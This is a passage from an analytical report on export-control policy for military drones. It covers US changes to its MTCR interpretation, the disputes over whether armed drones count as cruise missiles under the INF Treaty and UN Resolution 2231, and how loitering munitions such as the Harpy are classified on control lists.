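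The announcement did not amend the control lists or make clear to exporters which countries qualified. Wilson and Swope inferred that Australia and Britain did, because the White House mentioned AUKUS, their defence partnership with the United States. India also seemed likely to qualify, since the national security adviser announced the policy while visiting the country. Wilson and Swope called for a public list of eligible countries and for the State and Commerce Departments to revise their regulations to match the policy.

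In March 2025 the United States approved the sale of eight MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the Reaper, to Qatar, according to the Washington Institute's *How Washington’s Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*. Qatar is not an MTCR member, unlike the four past buyers of US Category I drones listed by the Congressional Research Service (France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom). The timing fits the memorandum, but the 2020 policy would also have allowed the sale, because the MQ-9B flies well below 800 km/h. CSIS wrote six months later that it was unclear whether officials had meaningfully implemented the memorandum.

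### The September 2025 decision

It was also uncertain at first whether the next administration would keep Biden's memorandum (Flatoff, 2025, *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls*), but it did. When the State Department announced on 15 September 2025 that it would review drone exports as it reviews those of crewed fighters, its fact sheet described the change as a complement to the memorandum and an extension of the 2020 policy. In a note on 3 September, the department had already told congressional committees that the change would let it decide requests more efficiently and open new markets. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes both documents.

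The National Law Review's *U.S. Department of State Eases Military Drone Export Review Policy* (2025) stresses that the new policy did not change any entry on the US Munitions List or the controls on civil drones. It also made little difference to exporters who relied on licence exemptions, since the State Department's rules allow very few exemptions for items on the MTCR annex. The main effect was on foreign military sales, in which the US government sells weapons to another government. These sales generally do not need an export licence, but the State Department still has to approve them.

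Officials did not specify which models qualified or what technical limits applied. Tom Karako, who directs the CSIS missile defence project and wrote its paper on the regime, described the change in a public discussion as treating all drones as aircraft (CSIS, *MTCR Reform*, 2025, transcript). Stone and Catchpole named Kratos, Anduril and General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, among the companies that would benefit. Kratos and Anduril both make jet drones to accompany fighters, so the decision seems to cover the aircraft that the speed threshold had excluded. The treatment of loitering munitions remained unclear.

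| Type of Category I system | Before July 2020 | From July 2020 | From January 2025 | From September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large drone below 800 km/h** | Strong presumption of denial | Case by case | Case by case | Like a crewed fighter |
| **Large drone at 800 km/h or above** | Strong presumption of denial | Strong presumption of denial | More flexible for certain partners | Apparently like a crewed fighter |
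| **Cruise or ballistic missile** | Strong presumption of denial | Strong presumption of denial | More flexible for certain partners | More flexible for certain partners |

The largest sale associated with the decision was a Saudi request for more than 100 MQ-9s. Stone and Catchpole reported that the new policy made the sale possible, and that it could become part of a $142 billion arms deal announced in May 2025. But the MQ-9 is slow enough that the presumption of denial stopped applying to it in 2020. If the sale was still blocked before the 2025 policy, either officials had continued to treat the drone strictly in practice, or the obstacle was something other than the presumption.

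Despite the comparison with fighters, the MTCR treats large drones differently. Its guidelines exempt crewed aircraft entirely, but a Reaper has no crew on board and remains on the annex. The State Department described the regime as an important part of national security policy and did not claim to have removed drones from it. It relied instead on the discretion each government has under the guidelines as the sole judge of its own exports.

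### Whether speed measures the danger

In arguing for the speed test, Ford said the regime's members wanted to restrict systems that a government could use to deliver a nuclear weapon. He thought ordinary slow drones were a poor choice for this, even if they could carry 500 kg for 300 km. He also argued that if members refused to sell such drones, buyers would go to suppliers outside the regime, who paid less attention to proliferation. He concluded that a looser rule would do more for non-proliferation than a strict one.

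The first part of this argument has some support. The Congressional Research Service notes that experts have worried for at least 25 years that buyers might convert drones into cruise missiles, but that RAND downplayed the risk in reports in 2014 and 2018. It is also unclear whether any country is acquiring drones for this purpose. Faster delivery systems are widely regarded as more effective, though the service considered the speed limit's effect on proliferation uncertain.

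Speed is a less convincing test for chemical and biological weapons, which the regime also covers. An aircraft can spray an agent without flying fast, and the MTCR already lists certain spraying drones whatever their range. Under the 2020 policy, officials would instead address this danger by refusing any sale if they judged that the buyer intended to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

Ford also argued that evidence can, by definition, overcome a presumption. He drew a comparison to the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial, and complained that members had come to treat the presumption of denial as a ban. The guidelines support his view, since they allow Category I exports on rare occasions. But the comparison is imperfect, because a court overcomes the presumption of innocence with evidence about one defendant, while the 2020 policy overcame the presumption of denial for a whole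 class of aircraft before any buyer had applied.

Ford also wrote more generally in his paper that even the wisest standards suffer with time if they depend on fixed technical parameters. For that reason, he wrote, his department tried to define irresponsible conduct in cyberspace by its effects rather than by the tools a state used. Yet his remedy for an outdated payload and range threshold was another fixed number. It remained in use for five years, until the State Department adopted a policy that, as far as officials have disclosed, does not use it.

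### Whether the exception would spread to missiles

In a speech in February 2018, weeks before the United States presented its speed proposal, Vann Van Diepen, a former acting assistant secretary of state, warned that other governments could use the argument for relaxing the controls on drones to relax the controls on missiles too. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of his reasoning, supporters of looser drone rules argued that militaries now used large drones routinely in conventional war, but militaries were also making more use of conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles.

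What he feared has partly happened. The MTCR's members have not made the collective decision he worried about, but US policy has moved in the direction he described, since Biden's memorandum applied to missiles as well as drones. Individual missile sales had gone ahead earlier. In 2021 SIPRI criticised a US decision to export Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can carry 500 kg for more than 1,000 km, saying it risked further weakening the norm against such transfers. However, the Tomahawk sale did not depend on any exception for drones, so it is weak evidence that exceptions for drones led to exceptions for missiles.

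Karako accepts the connection between drones and missiles but draws the opposite conclusion. He called the September 2025 change welcome but wholly insufficient, pointing out that the State Department cited the need to update controls on "missile technology" and then updated them only for drones. He thinks the United States should replace the strong presumption of denial with a strong presumption of approval when close allies seek to buy either missiles or drones.

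Karako gives several reasons. Governments created the regime to stop the spread of Scud-type missiles to Soviet client states, and some of those states now supply missiles to others. Allies need large numbers of conventional missiles to deter Russia and China. Allies that cannot get them may seek nuclear protection of their own. He cites former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe's suggestion in February 2022 that Japan might consider a nuclear sharing arrangement with the United States.

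He would keep the annex as a guide to what adversaries should not receive, and he would keep the rule against undercutting another member's refusal. A bill in Congress would make a narrower change, ending the presumption for NATO members, major non-NATO allies and the United States' Five Eyes intelligence partners.

Two historical cases help to explain his scepticism about limits based on a machine's properties:

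- **South Korea's missiles.** A US–South Korean arrangement limited South Korean missiles to a range of 180 km and a payload of 500 kg in 1979. The two governments raised the range to 300 km in 1997 and to 800 km in 2012, then dropped all the limits in 2021.
- **Bombs from balloons.** A Hague declaration of 1907 prohibits the parties from dropping explosives from balloons. Aeroplanes soon did the same job, which made the rule obsolete, but the United States is still a party to it.

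The balloon case is more useful for thinking about drones because its drafters tied the rule to one machine, although another could produce the same effect. A cruise missile rule that exempts reusable drones could have a similar gap, since a buyer could load a large drone with explosives and fly it into a target.

Karako's history also gives a reason for caution about a presumption of approval, which would rest on the belief that allies will not pass on what they receive. In 1978, Taiwan tested a ballistic missile called the Ching Feng, which allegedly drew on American Lance missile technology and on designs that Israel had passed on. Karako describes this as an early sign that the spread of missiles to allies could be difficult to contain.

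Van Diepen and Karako also disagree about the effect on industry. Van Diepen expects that US support for other countries' missile and drone programmes will create competitors for American companies. Kari Bingen, who took part in the same CSIS discussion as Karako, expects foreign sales to pay for American research and keep new companies in business. Both could be right, because they are describing different exports, and a country that receives the technology to build drones may become a rival rather than a customer for finished ones. Karako favours both kinds of export, including help with production facilities, which the MTCR guidelines prohibit.

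### Objections to acting alone

The Arms Control Association, a US advocacy and research group, objected mainly to the way the United States made its changes. The MTCR has no means of enforcement, so it works only if members believe that the others will show restraint. Kimball said the chief concern about the 2020 decision was that other producers of drones and missiles would also sidestep the guidelines. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, who also sat on the association's board, argued that the decision allowed others to ignore international restraints and put economic benefits ahead of security and human rights. Senator Bob Menendez also objected on human rights grounds, saying he expected more deadly weapons to reach governments that abuse their own people.

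Van Diepen raised the same concern about the 2025 memorandum. If the United States claims national discretion to arm its friends, it will find it harder to object when another country does the same for its own friends. He thought this especially likely with space launch vehicles, because their technology is largely interchangeable with that of ballistic missiles. Western governments had long cited that overlap as their reason for opposing space launch programmes in Iran and North Korea.

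US officials answered the complaint about procedure by saying that they had spent more than two years seeking agreement and had amended their proposal to meet other members' concerns, but had failed because the consensus rule gave every member a veto. Wilson and Swope add that no friend or adversary of the United States had ever adopted its strict interpretation, so in their view the United States was giving up sales without much benefit to non-proliferation. They suggested that the members might eventually have to decide without Russia or form a separate group.

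Supporters replied to human rights concerns by noting that governments also restrict sales of fighter aircraft. Karako pointed out that the many restrictions on those sales, including some that concern human rights, would apply to drones as well. Their effect would depend largely on how strictly officials apply them.

The critics' main prediction is difficult to test. Kimball, Kuramitsu and Van Diepen do not name any government that has cited the American policy to justify a particular export. The lack of an example is not strong evidence against the prediction, because governments rarely publish their reasons for approving an arms sale, and governments outside the regime do not need a precedent to approve one.

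The other members have not responded publicly as a group. The first plenary after the 2020 decision was held in Sochi, and Murphy (2021), a statement from that meeting, does not mention the decision. In it, the members praised the guidelines as an international benchmark and reaffirmed the value of their technical work. Since any member can block a joint statement, the silence may mean that the members disagreed, and it should not be read as consent.

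The MTCR has published less about its later meetings. SIPRI records a plenary in Rio de Janeiro in autumn 2023, but in December 2025 the news page of the MTCR website listed no plenary report after the one from Montreux in October 2022. Brazil became chair in November 2023, and the MTCR still listed it as chair in July 2026. The chair normally changes at a plenary, so a term of more than two and a half years suggests that the members have had trouble holding one or agreeing on a successor.

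SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter in its 2026 yearbook, reports that the export control regimes still made incremental updates to their lists in 2025 and that nobody made a significant effort to dismantle them. It also finds that states increasingly create new controls alone or through other groups. The American decisions on drones follow that pattern, but they relaxed a control, while many of the other measures added one.

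### Whether restraint handed the market to China and Turkey

Supporters of all three US decisions argued that the United States had refused to sell large drones, that buyers had gone to China and Turkey instead, and that the refusals had cost American companies sales without stopping the spread of drones. Kuramitsu reports that an unnamed US official told Reuters in 2025 that the new policy would make the United States the leading supplier of drones, a position it had been yielding to Turkish and Chinese sellers.

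The best evidence for this claim comes from the Middle East. The Washington Institute lists Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq as US partners that bought Chinese drones, and reports that many countries in the region turned to outside suppliers after repeated rejections from Washington. Some later worked with China on manufacturing. Kimball, who opposed the 2020 decision, confirms that the United States had refused requests from Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. In these two cases, at least, the refusals did not stop the buyers from getting large drones. CSIS adds that Chinese drones come without the restrictions on use that the United States attaches to its own, so a refusal could reduce Washington's influence over how the buyer behaved.

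Turkey fits the claim less well. As an MTCR partner, it has accepted the same guidelines as the United States, so its success cannot be the result of staying outside the regime. Its best-known export, the Bayraktar TB2, weighs about 700 kg at take-off and carries about 150 kg. That payload is far below the 500 kg threshold, so the strong presumption of denial does not apply and the drone needed no exception.

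CSIS attributes Ukraine's use of Bayraktar TB2s instead of American drones in February 2022 to MTCR restrictions on US systems. Those restrictions could explain why Ukraine had no Reapers, but not why it had no American equivalent of the TB2, which the United States could have considered case by case under the guidelines. Stohl argued in 2020 that demand was moving towards smaller drones that Category I does not cover, so she did not expect the new policy to win back customers from China or Israel.

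Some of the refusals also had causes other than the MTCR. Kuramitsu reports that the United States had not been selling or donating large drones to Ukraine for fear that enemies would obtain advanced technology. The Washington Institute describes the same reluctance towards other buyers and considers it justified. In Congress, members of both parties had tried to block major arms sales to governments with poor human rights records. Changing how officials apply the MTCR does not remove these obstacles, which may be one reason the 2020 decision had so little visible effect.

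Rankings of drone exporters don't settle the matter, because they disagree on whether Turkey leads and depend on which drones the compilers count. Including small loitering munitions and one-way attack drones will favour countries that ship them by the thousand, while counting only large reusable drones will favour other suppliers. Only a count of large drones bears directly on Category I, and even that would not show how many buyers would have chosen an American drone if Washington had offered one.

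A fair test would compare countries that the United States refused with similar countries that it did not, and record how soon each acquired a large armed drone and from whom. The Gulf cases suggest that refused buyers with money could find another supplier. They don't show what happened to poorer buyers, or how long a refusal delayed a purchase. A delay may be useful if the aim is to slow a weapon's spread. A refusal can also keep the exporter's technology from being captured or copied, even when the buyer gets a similar drone from someone else.

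## When a drone counts as a cruise missile: two treaty and sanctions disputes

Under the MTCR, each government is the sole judge of its own exports, so two governments can interpret the same entry differently without either breaking a rule. When a treaty or Security Council resolution uses similar terms, such a disagreement can lead one government to accuse another of breaking international law. The United States and Russia argued for almost two decades over whether American armed drones were banned cruise missiles. In 2022, Western governments and Iran began disputing whether a UN restriction on missile technology covered Iranian drones.

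### The INF Treaty's definition

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, according to the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*.

The treaty text, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), defines a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays in the air by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. The treaty banned ground-launched cruise missiles within the prohibited range if they were also "weapon-delivery vehicles".

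The treaty did not define that last phrase, so the two governments agreed on a definition in an exchange of notes in May 1988. It covered any missile in the range band that a party had flight-tested or deployed "to carry or be used as a weapon". A weapon was any device designed to damage or destroy a target, which included both conventional and nuclear warheads. Vehicles that delivered no weapon remained legal.

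An armed MQ-9 Reaper meets most of these conditions:

| Element | Armed MQ-9 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| **Unmanned** | Its crew is on the ground | Yes |
| **Self-propelled** | It has an engine and propeller | Yes |
| **Flies by aerodynamic lift** | Wings hold it up for the whole flight | Yes |
| **Weapon-delivery vehicle** | The US Air Force has tested and used it with missiles and bombs | Yes |
| **Range of 500 to 5,500 km** | About 1,850 km | Yes |
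| **Ground-launched** | It takes off from a runway | Disputed |
| **Missile** | It lands and flies again | Disputed |

### The Pentagon's doubts in 2000

American officials also questioned whether the treaty allowed armed drones. The treaty prompted Congress to limit the Pentagon's joint drone office to "nonlethal" aircraft, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*. In 2000 the Air Force decided to arm the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, with Hellfire anti-tank missiles. A Defense Department committee, the Compliance Review Group, first had to determine whether an armed Predator would be a ground-launched cruise missile.

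Under Article VII of the treaty, once a party had flight-tested a missile for weapon delivery, every missile of that type counted as a weapon-delivery vehicle. If the Predator was a cruise missile, a single armed test flight could have brought the whole fleet under the ban.

While they waited for a decision, the engineers could not attach a missile to a complete Predator. According to the Mitchell Institute (2022), they instead took the wings off, propped them on sawhorses and ran wires from a missile on one wing to the flight computer in the fuselage. By mid-October they had done all the work they could. Ramon Lopez reported in Flight International that the treaty question had put the flight tests on hold and that the Predator's range fell within the prohibited band.

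The committee cleared the project in December, and the team fired a live Hellfire from a Predator in flight the following February. The Pentagon has released the approval memo, *Compliance Certification of Predator Tests and the DARPA/USAF X-45A* (US Department of Defense, 2000), but blacked out the legal reasoning. The memo warns that some changes, such as plans to base uncrewed combat aircraft in Europe, would need another review. That warning may have had little to do with the INF Treaty, because the review also covered a treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

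Aerospaceweb's *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty* attributes the decision to officials' belief that the phrase "weapon-delivery vehicle" was specific enough to exclude armed drones. That explanation is hard to accept without the original reasoning, because the 1988 notes define the phrase broadly enough to include a vehicle that carries missiles.

### Russia's charge and the American reply

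Russia says it has raised the issue since 2001. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019) says that heavy combat drones "fully come under the definition" of a ground-launched cruise missile and accuses the United States of unilaterally removing them from the treaty's scope. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) gives the Reaper and the Avenger, a jet drone, as examples of the drones in Russia's complaint.

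Russia pressed the charge publicly in 2014, after the United States accused it of testing a banned cruise missile. The timing suggests a tactical motive, but that motive does not affect what the treaty means.

The State Department answered in a fact sheet quoted in DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017). The department argued that "missile" in the treaty meant only one-way systems, so the treaty did not restrict the Predator, the Reaper or other American armed drones, which were "two-way, reusable systems". It added that Russian firms had been developing armed drones for years.

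Thomas Moore, a former Senate staff member, offered a different defence in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014). He argued that Russia had provided no evidence that any American drone was a weapon-delivery vehicle. But Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, wrote on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2014), that a literal reading of the definition in the 1988 notes seemed to support Russia. Moore's defence was also factually weak, since American drones had been firing missiles in combat since 2001.

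### How far the text supports each side

Russia's best evidence is that the treaty defines a ballistic missile as "a missile" with a ballistic trajectory but a cruise missile as a "vehicle". The cruise missile definition does not distinguish between vehicles that return and vehicles that don't. The American reply depends on reading the ordinary meaning of "missile" into a definition whose drafters used a broader word.

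The ratification record also supports Russia's case. A reader's comment on Podvig's post quotes a 1988 report by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which gave reconnaissance drones as an example of cruise missiles that the treaty excluded because they were not weapon-delivery vehicles. Drones would not have needed that exclusion if they had never met the definition of a cruise missile. By the same logic, a reconnaissance drone could lose the exclusion once armed. As late as the 107th Congress (2001–2002), the chair of a US Senate hearing on cruise missile proliferation said that an armed drone "technically is a type of cruise missile", though he was not interpreting the treaty.

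Other articles of the treaty favour the US position. The treaty measures a cruise missile's range from the point of launch to the "point of impact", and a Reaper that lands safely has no point of impact. It defines a launcher as a fixed launcher or a mobile vehicle that carries, raises and fires the missile, which does not describe a runway. Podvig acknowledged the argument that aircraft take off and only missiles are launched, but thought drones could arguably be closer to missiles.

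Another commenter argued that a remotely piloted drone resembled a crewed aircraft at least as much as a cruise missile. Podvig replied that this made no difference under the definition. The vehicle only had to be unmanned, so a Reaper whose crew approved every shot counted the same as a drone that chose its own targets.

Russia had the better case on the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, but the rest of the treaty better supported the American position. The American reading sensibly explains what the negotiators wanted to eliminate, but it relies on a rule about one-way flight that they did not write into the treaty.

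### What the treaty's end left unresolved

The treaty set up a Special Verification Commission where the parties could discuss compliance, but it could settle a question only if they agreed. The United States says it explained its position on armed drones there in detail. In December 2018 the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the problem "remains unsolved" and should be resolved within the treaty, according to Interfax's *Issue of U.S.' strike drones must be resolved within legal framework*. The United States withdrew eight months later over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile.

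*The INF Treaty* (2019), an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, argues that the treaty's rigidity may have contributed to its failure. It recommends that future agreements include more flexible ways to review their terms and resolve disputes.

Both governments' readings of the treaty would cover one-way attack drones. A drone like the Shahed-136 takes off from a ground launcher, flies well over 500 km and destroys itself at the target. Russia's reading would cover it because it is an armed, winged, uncrewed vehicle, and the American reading would cover it because it does not return. If the treaty were still in force, neither country could legally build one. The status of reusable armed drones would remain an open question for the drafters of any successor treaty.

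### How Resolution 2231 borrowed the MTCR list

The Shahed was at the centre of a later dispute under a different text. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) endorsed the nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. Paragraph 4 of its Annex B required the Council's approval, case by case, before any state transferred certain items to or from Iran. It covered:

- all items "set out in S/2015/546"
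- any items that "the State determines could contribute to the development of nuclear weapon delivery systems".

The UN library's record of the United Nations' *Letter dated 16 July 2015 from the Permanent Representative* (2015) shows that S/2015/546 is a short American letter with the MTCR's list attached. By citing that document number, the Council adopted the regime's whole list of equipment, software and technology.

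An MTCR partner may approve a Category II export on its own judgement, and a country outside the regime has no duty to follow the list. The resolution, however, required every UN member to get the Council's approval for items in both categories. A drone that could fly 300 km therefore needed approval whatever its payload. The Shahed-136, whose range and payload place it only in Category II, needed the same approval as a large ballistic missile.

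The resolution also fixed the edition of the missile technology list. For nuclear equipment, Annex B refers to the most recent versions of the relevant lists, as updated by the Council, but paragraph 4 has no such wording for missile technology.

The restriction was due to end on 18 October 2023, eight years after the nuclear deal's Adoption Day, or sooner if the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. A separate restriction on conventional arms from Iran had ended in October 2020, after five years, so when Russia began to use Iranian drones against Ukraine in 2022, critics turned to the missile list instead.

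### The letters of October 2022

Ukraine wrote to the UN Secretary-General on 17 October 2022, and France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States followed on 21 October. All five alleged that Iran had transferred drones to Russia in breach of paragraph 4. The letters concerned two families of drones, the reusable Mohajer and the Shahed, whose best-known model is a one-way attack drone. The MTCR list treats both kinds alike, so this time nobody had to decide whether a reusable drone counts as a missile.

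The UN Secretary-General's report *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2022) summarises the correspondence. The Western states and Ukraine asked the UN to inspect the drones. They also alleged that a UN asset freeze covered the maker of some of the drones, which would have made the transfer unlawful for a second reason.

Iran denied that it had supplied drones "for use in the conflict in Ukraine", which is narrower than denying that it had supplied any to Russia. It also argued that paragraph 4 restricted only items that could contribute to nuclear weapon delivery systems, and said it had never produced or supplied such items. Russia wrote to express its "most serious concerns" about the letter from France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

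### Whether the nuclear wording limited the list

Iran's interpretation is hard to reconcile with the grammar of paragraph 4. The paragraph covers all items in the MTCR document, and the words "and of any items" introduce a second group, those that a state determines could contribute to nuclear delivery. If that condition also applied to the first group, the reference to the MTCR document would add almost nothing, because the second group would already include every item that met the condition.

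Iran had a better argument based on the resolution's purpose. The Council was dealing with a nuclear programme, and if it approved a transfer, Iran had to promise not to use the item to develop nuclear delivery systems. A Shahed-136 with a 50 kg warhead is poorly suited to delivering a nuclear weapon. When the Council copied the MTCR list into the resolution, it included entries that governments had written partly to cover chemical and biological weapons.

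The same list also caused a dispute over ballistic missiles. Paragraph 3 called on Iran not to undertake activity related to missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons". France, Germany and the United Kingdom argued that Iran's new Rezvan missile was in the MTCR's Category I and was therefore inherently capable of delivering them. Iran replied that the regime's definition was not universally accepted. Russia, although a member of the regime, said the Category I criteria "cannot be used to determine" what a missile was designed for. A missile's range and payload are better evidence of what it could carry than of what its designers intended.

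### Why the Council reached no finding

The UN Secretariat could examine weapons when a government gave it access. In October 2022 its staff travelled to Britain to inspect cruise missile parts that the Royal Navy had seized south of Iran. They compared the engines, steering systems and part numbers with earlier finds and observed features consistent with missiles of Iranian origin. The December report recorded only that the Secretariat was "examining the available information" about the drones in Ukraine.

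Even a clear technical report would not have settled the legal question. Resolution 2231 had ended the earlier sanctions resolutions, including the one that maintained a panel of experts, and left the Council to deal with alleged breaches directly. Russia, the alleged buyer, was a permanent member with a veto. The Council had made no finding when paragraph 4 expired.

In both disputes, the governments that disagreed about the text would also have had to settle its meaning. Neither the INF Treaty nor Resolution 2231 had an equivalent of the rulings that American exporters can request from the State Department. A government that copies a technical list into a binding text also copies the list's ambiguities, so it needs to provide for someone other than the parties to resolve them.

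### The expiry in 2023 and the return of sanctions in 2025

After paragraph 4 expired on 18 October 2023, Iran no longer needed the Council's approval to send Shaheds to Russia. The restrictions returned two years later because of Iran's nuclear programme, not its drones.

Under Resolution 2231's snapback procedure, any participant in the nuclear deal could notify the Council that another was failing to keep its commitments. The older sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran. The procedure made it possible to act without a neutral judge or an agreed finding, but it also let one participant's complaint decide the outcome.

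France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025, according to Covington's *Reimposition of UN-Mandated Sanctions Against Iran and Additional EU and UK Sanctions* (2025). The Council rejected a Russian and Chinese attempt to delay the process, and six earlier resolutions came back into force at midnight GMT on 28 September. The resolutions impose an arms embargo, asset freezes, and trade restrictions on items with nuclear or missile applications, according to Nichols's *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* (2025). They also let states seize and dispose of prohibited cargo.

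The most important provision for drones is in Resolution 1747 of 2007, which bars Iran from exporting "any arms or related materiel" and requires other states to prohibit their nationals from buying them. The provision sets no minimum range and does not mention nuclear delivery. A Shahed with a warhead is a weapon on any ordinary reading, so Iran's argument about paragraph 4 would not help it here. States could still disagree about whether the provision covers an unarmed reconnaissance drone or an engine that also has civil uses.

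The restored text on ballistic missiles is also broader. It covers missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons" and omits the word "designed", on which Iran had relied. The Washington Institute notes that Iran used to insist that none of its missiles were designed to carry nuclear weapons.

Iran's president called the return of sanctions "unfair, unjust and illegal", according to Rudaw (2025). The Soufan Center (2025) expected Russia and China to mostly ignore them. The broader wording will therefore do little to stop drone shipments to Russia unless other states intercept them or cut off the supply of parts.

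## Loitering munitions: a weapon without a category

A loitering munition searches an area like a reconnaissance drone, then destroys itself on the target like a missile. On many models, the operator can call off the attack. The Spike Firefly, a small Israeli munition with rotors, can also return to the soldier who launched it.

Most control lists have one entry for missiles and another for aircraft, so an exporter could often place the same munition in either.

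### How the Harpy finds a target

Israel Aircraft Industries built the Harpy to destroy the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles. Shichor (2005), in *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China*, describes it as a delta-winged drone with a range of 500 km, which a crew launches from a ground vehicle behind the battle zone. An attack has four steps:

1. Before launch, the crew sets the search area and the kinds of radar signal that the Harpy should attack.
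2. The Harpy flies to the area and circles.
3. Its receiver picks up a signal of the right kind.
4. It dives at the source and explodes. Flight International gives the weight of the warhead as 32 kg.

The crew chooses the type of target and the general area, and the munition's sensor and software then determine which object it strikes and when. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Harpy-class munitions with the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defence systems as weapons that can select and engage targets without a person triggering each shot. Those three systems mostly protect a ship or a site from incoming threats, while a Harpy searches for its target far from the people who launched it.

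The method has a weakness. A radar crew that stops transmitting gives the Harpy nothing to aim at.

Its range and light warhead put the Harpy in the MTCR's Category II.

### The sale to China

China bought Harpys in 1994, according to Flight International. Shichor reports that Israel had sold China about a hundred by 1999, for $55–70 million. Israel told the US government about the deal, and American officials were unhappy but did not explicitly object. The sale became public in July 2002, when the *Washington Times* reported that several Harpys had appeared at a Chinese military exercise in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan.

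In 2003 Israel agreed to renew China's stock of spare parts, and Harpy components probably arrived in Israel in August 2004. The Israeli government considered the work part of the original contract. By December the Pentagon believed the work was an upgrade, possibly with sensors that could find a radar even after its crew had switched it off. The United States demanded that Israel stop the work and keep the components, which belonged to China.

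The Harpy contained no American subsystems, so the United States could not block the work through its re-export controls and used other kinds of pressure instead. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales* cites Israeli press reports that Washington had suspended cooperation with the Israeli Air Force on the Joint Strike Fighter and demanded details of more than 60 Israeli deals with China. The House of Representatives also passed a bill that would have barred the Pentagon for five years from buying anything from a company that transferred arms to China.

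Israel gave way. In May 2005, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported in *Harpy UAV compromise with US* that China would not get the upgrade. In August, the two defence ministries announced an understanding about future sales. The UN's *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales* quotes Israel's ambassador, who described mutual consultation as the understanding's main principle, and a Pentagon spokesman, who said the United States would have no veto. An expert told Arms Control Today that the first step would be to end the Harpy deal and compensate China. Israel had already agreed to pay China $350 million after American pressure ended the sale of its Phalcon radar aircraft.

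### Whether autonomy played a part in the objection

None of these accounts gives autonomy as a reason for the American objection. In 2004 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, singled out the sale. It noted that the drones could "detect, attack, and destroy radar emitters", but its concern was the threat to command centres on Taiwan and to American forces nearby. Shichor calls the Harpy an "autonomous weapon system" only when describing how it works.

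The course of the dispute also makes it unlikely that Washington was secretly objecting to autonomy. The original Harpy already found its own targets, and Washington let that sale go ahead. Israel had reportedly sold Taiwan a newer model with the sensors that worried the Pentagon. Shichor mentions no American complaint about that sale, which differed from the disputed deal in its buyer.

Flight International reported that the manufacturer was planning an improved Harpy with a second, optical sensor and a data link that would let troops on the ground assign drones to particular targets. It isn't clear that China would have received this version. If it had, the United States would have been blocking a weapon under more human direction than the one it had tolerated in the 1990s.

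The sensor that the Pentagon feared does concern targeting, since finding silent radars lets a Harpy attack more targets by itself. But officials treated it as they would a longer range or a larger warhead, as something that made the weapon more dangerous in Chinese hands.

### Two possible entries on the Wassenaar list

The Wassenaar munitions list has two entries that could apply to a Harpy:

- **ML4** covers bombs, rockets, missiles and other explosive devices that are specially designed for military use.
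- **ML10** covers aircraft that are specially designed or modified for military use. Its paragraph on uncrewed aircraft includes remotely piloted vehicles and "autonomous programmable vehicles".

Neither ML4 nor ML10 mentions loitering munitions. Officials will look to ML4 if they stress the warhead and the one-way mission, or to ML10 if they stress the wings and the hours of searching. The word "autonomous" in ML10 refers only to flight.

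The choice hardly affects whether the exporter needs a licence, because both entries require one and neither sets a minimum range, payload or endurance. A Switchblade 300 is therefore a controlled munition in every Wassenaar state, even though it falls outside the MTCR's entries on complete systems. Both entries also cover launchers and control equipment, and a separate entry covers software specially designed for listed items.

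The choice matters more for a hobby drone converted into a weapon. The airframe was not designed for military use, so a strict reader might keep it out of ML4, at least until it carries a warhead. ML10 also covers aircraft "modified" for military use, which describes the conversion well.

The choice of category also affects what other governments learn. Wassenaar states report military drones with aircraft but missiles separately, so two states could export the same loitering munition and report it under different headings.

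The EU's common military list and Britain's national list use the same two entries, so exporters there have the same choice to make.

### The same choice on the US Munitions List

Category IV of the US Munitions List covers missiles, rockets, bombs and similar weapons. It has separate lines for missiles that meet the MTCR's range and payload thresholds, lighter missiles that can fly at least 300 km, anti-tank missiles, and all other missiles. Category VIII covers aircraft and has a line for armed drones.

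A company that makes a Switchblade-sized weapon could thus cite the entry for other missiles or the one for armed drones. Either way, it needs a State Department licence and, because both categories treat these weapons as significant military equipment, a signed form DSP-83 from the buyer.

The difference is greater for suppliers of parts. Many components that the Munitions List does not name fall under the Commerce Control List, which has one entry for missile parts (9A604) and another for military aircraft parts (9A610). A supplier of wings or motors for a loitering munition has to know whether the munition is classified as a missile or an aircraft before it can classify its own product.

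American officials have used both descriptions. In June 2024 the US government notified Congress of two possible sales to Taiwan. It listed the Switchblade 300s as "all up rounds", a common term for complete, ready-to-fire missiles. It listed the Altius 600M-V as an unmanned aerial vehicle, although it too can carry a warhead into its target. This suggests that the makers' descriptions have some influence, though a sales notice does not decide where an item belongs on the Munitions List.

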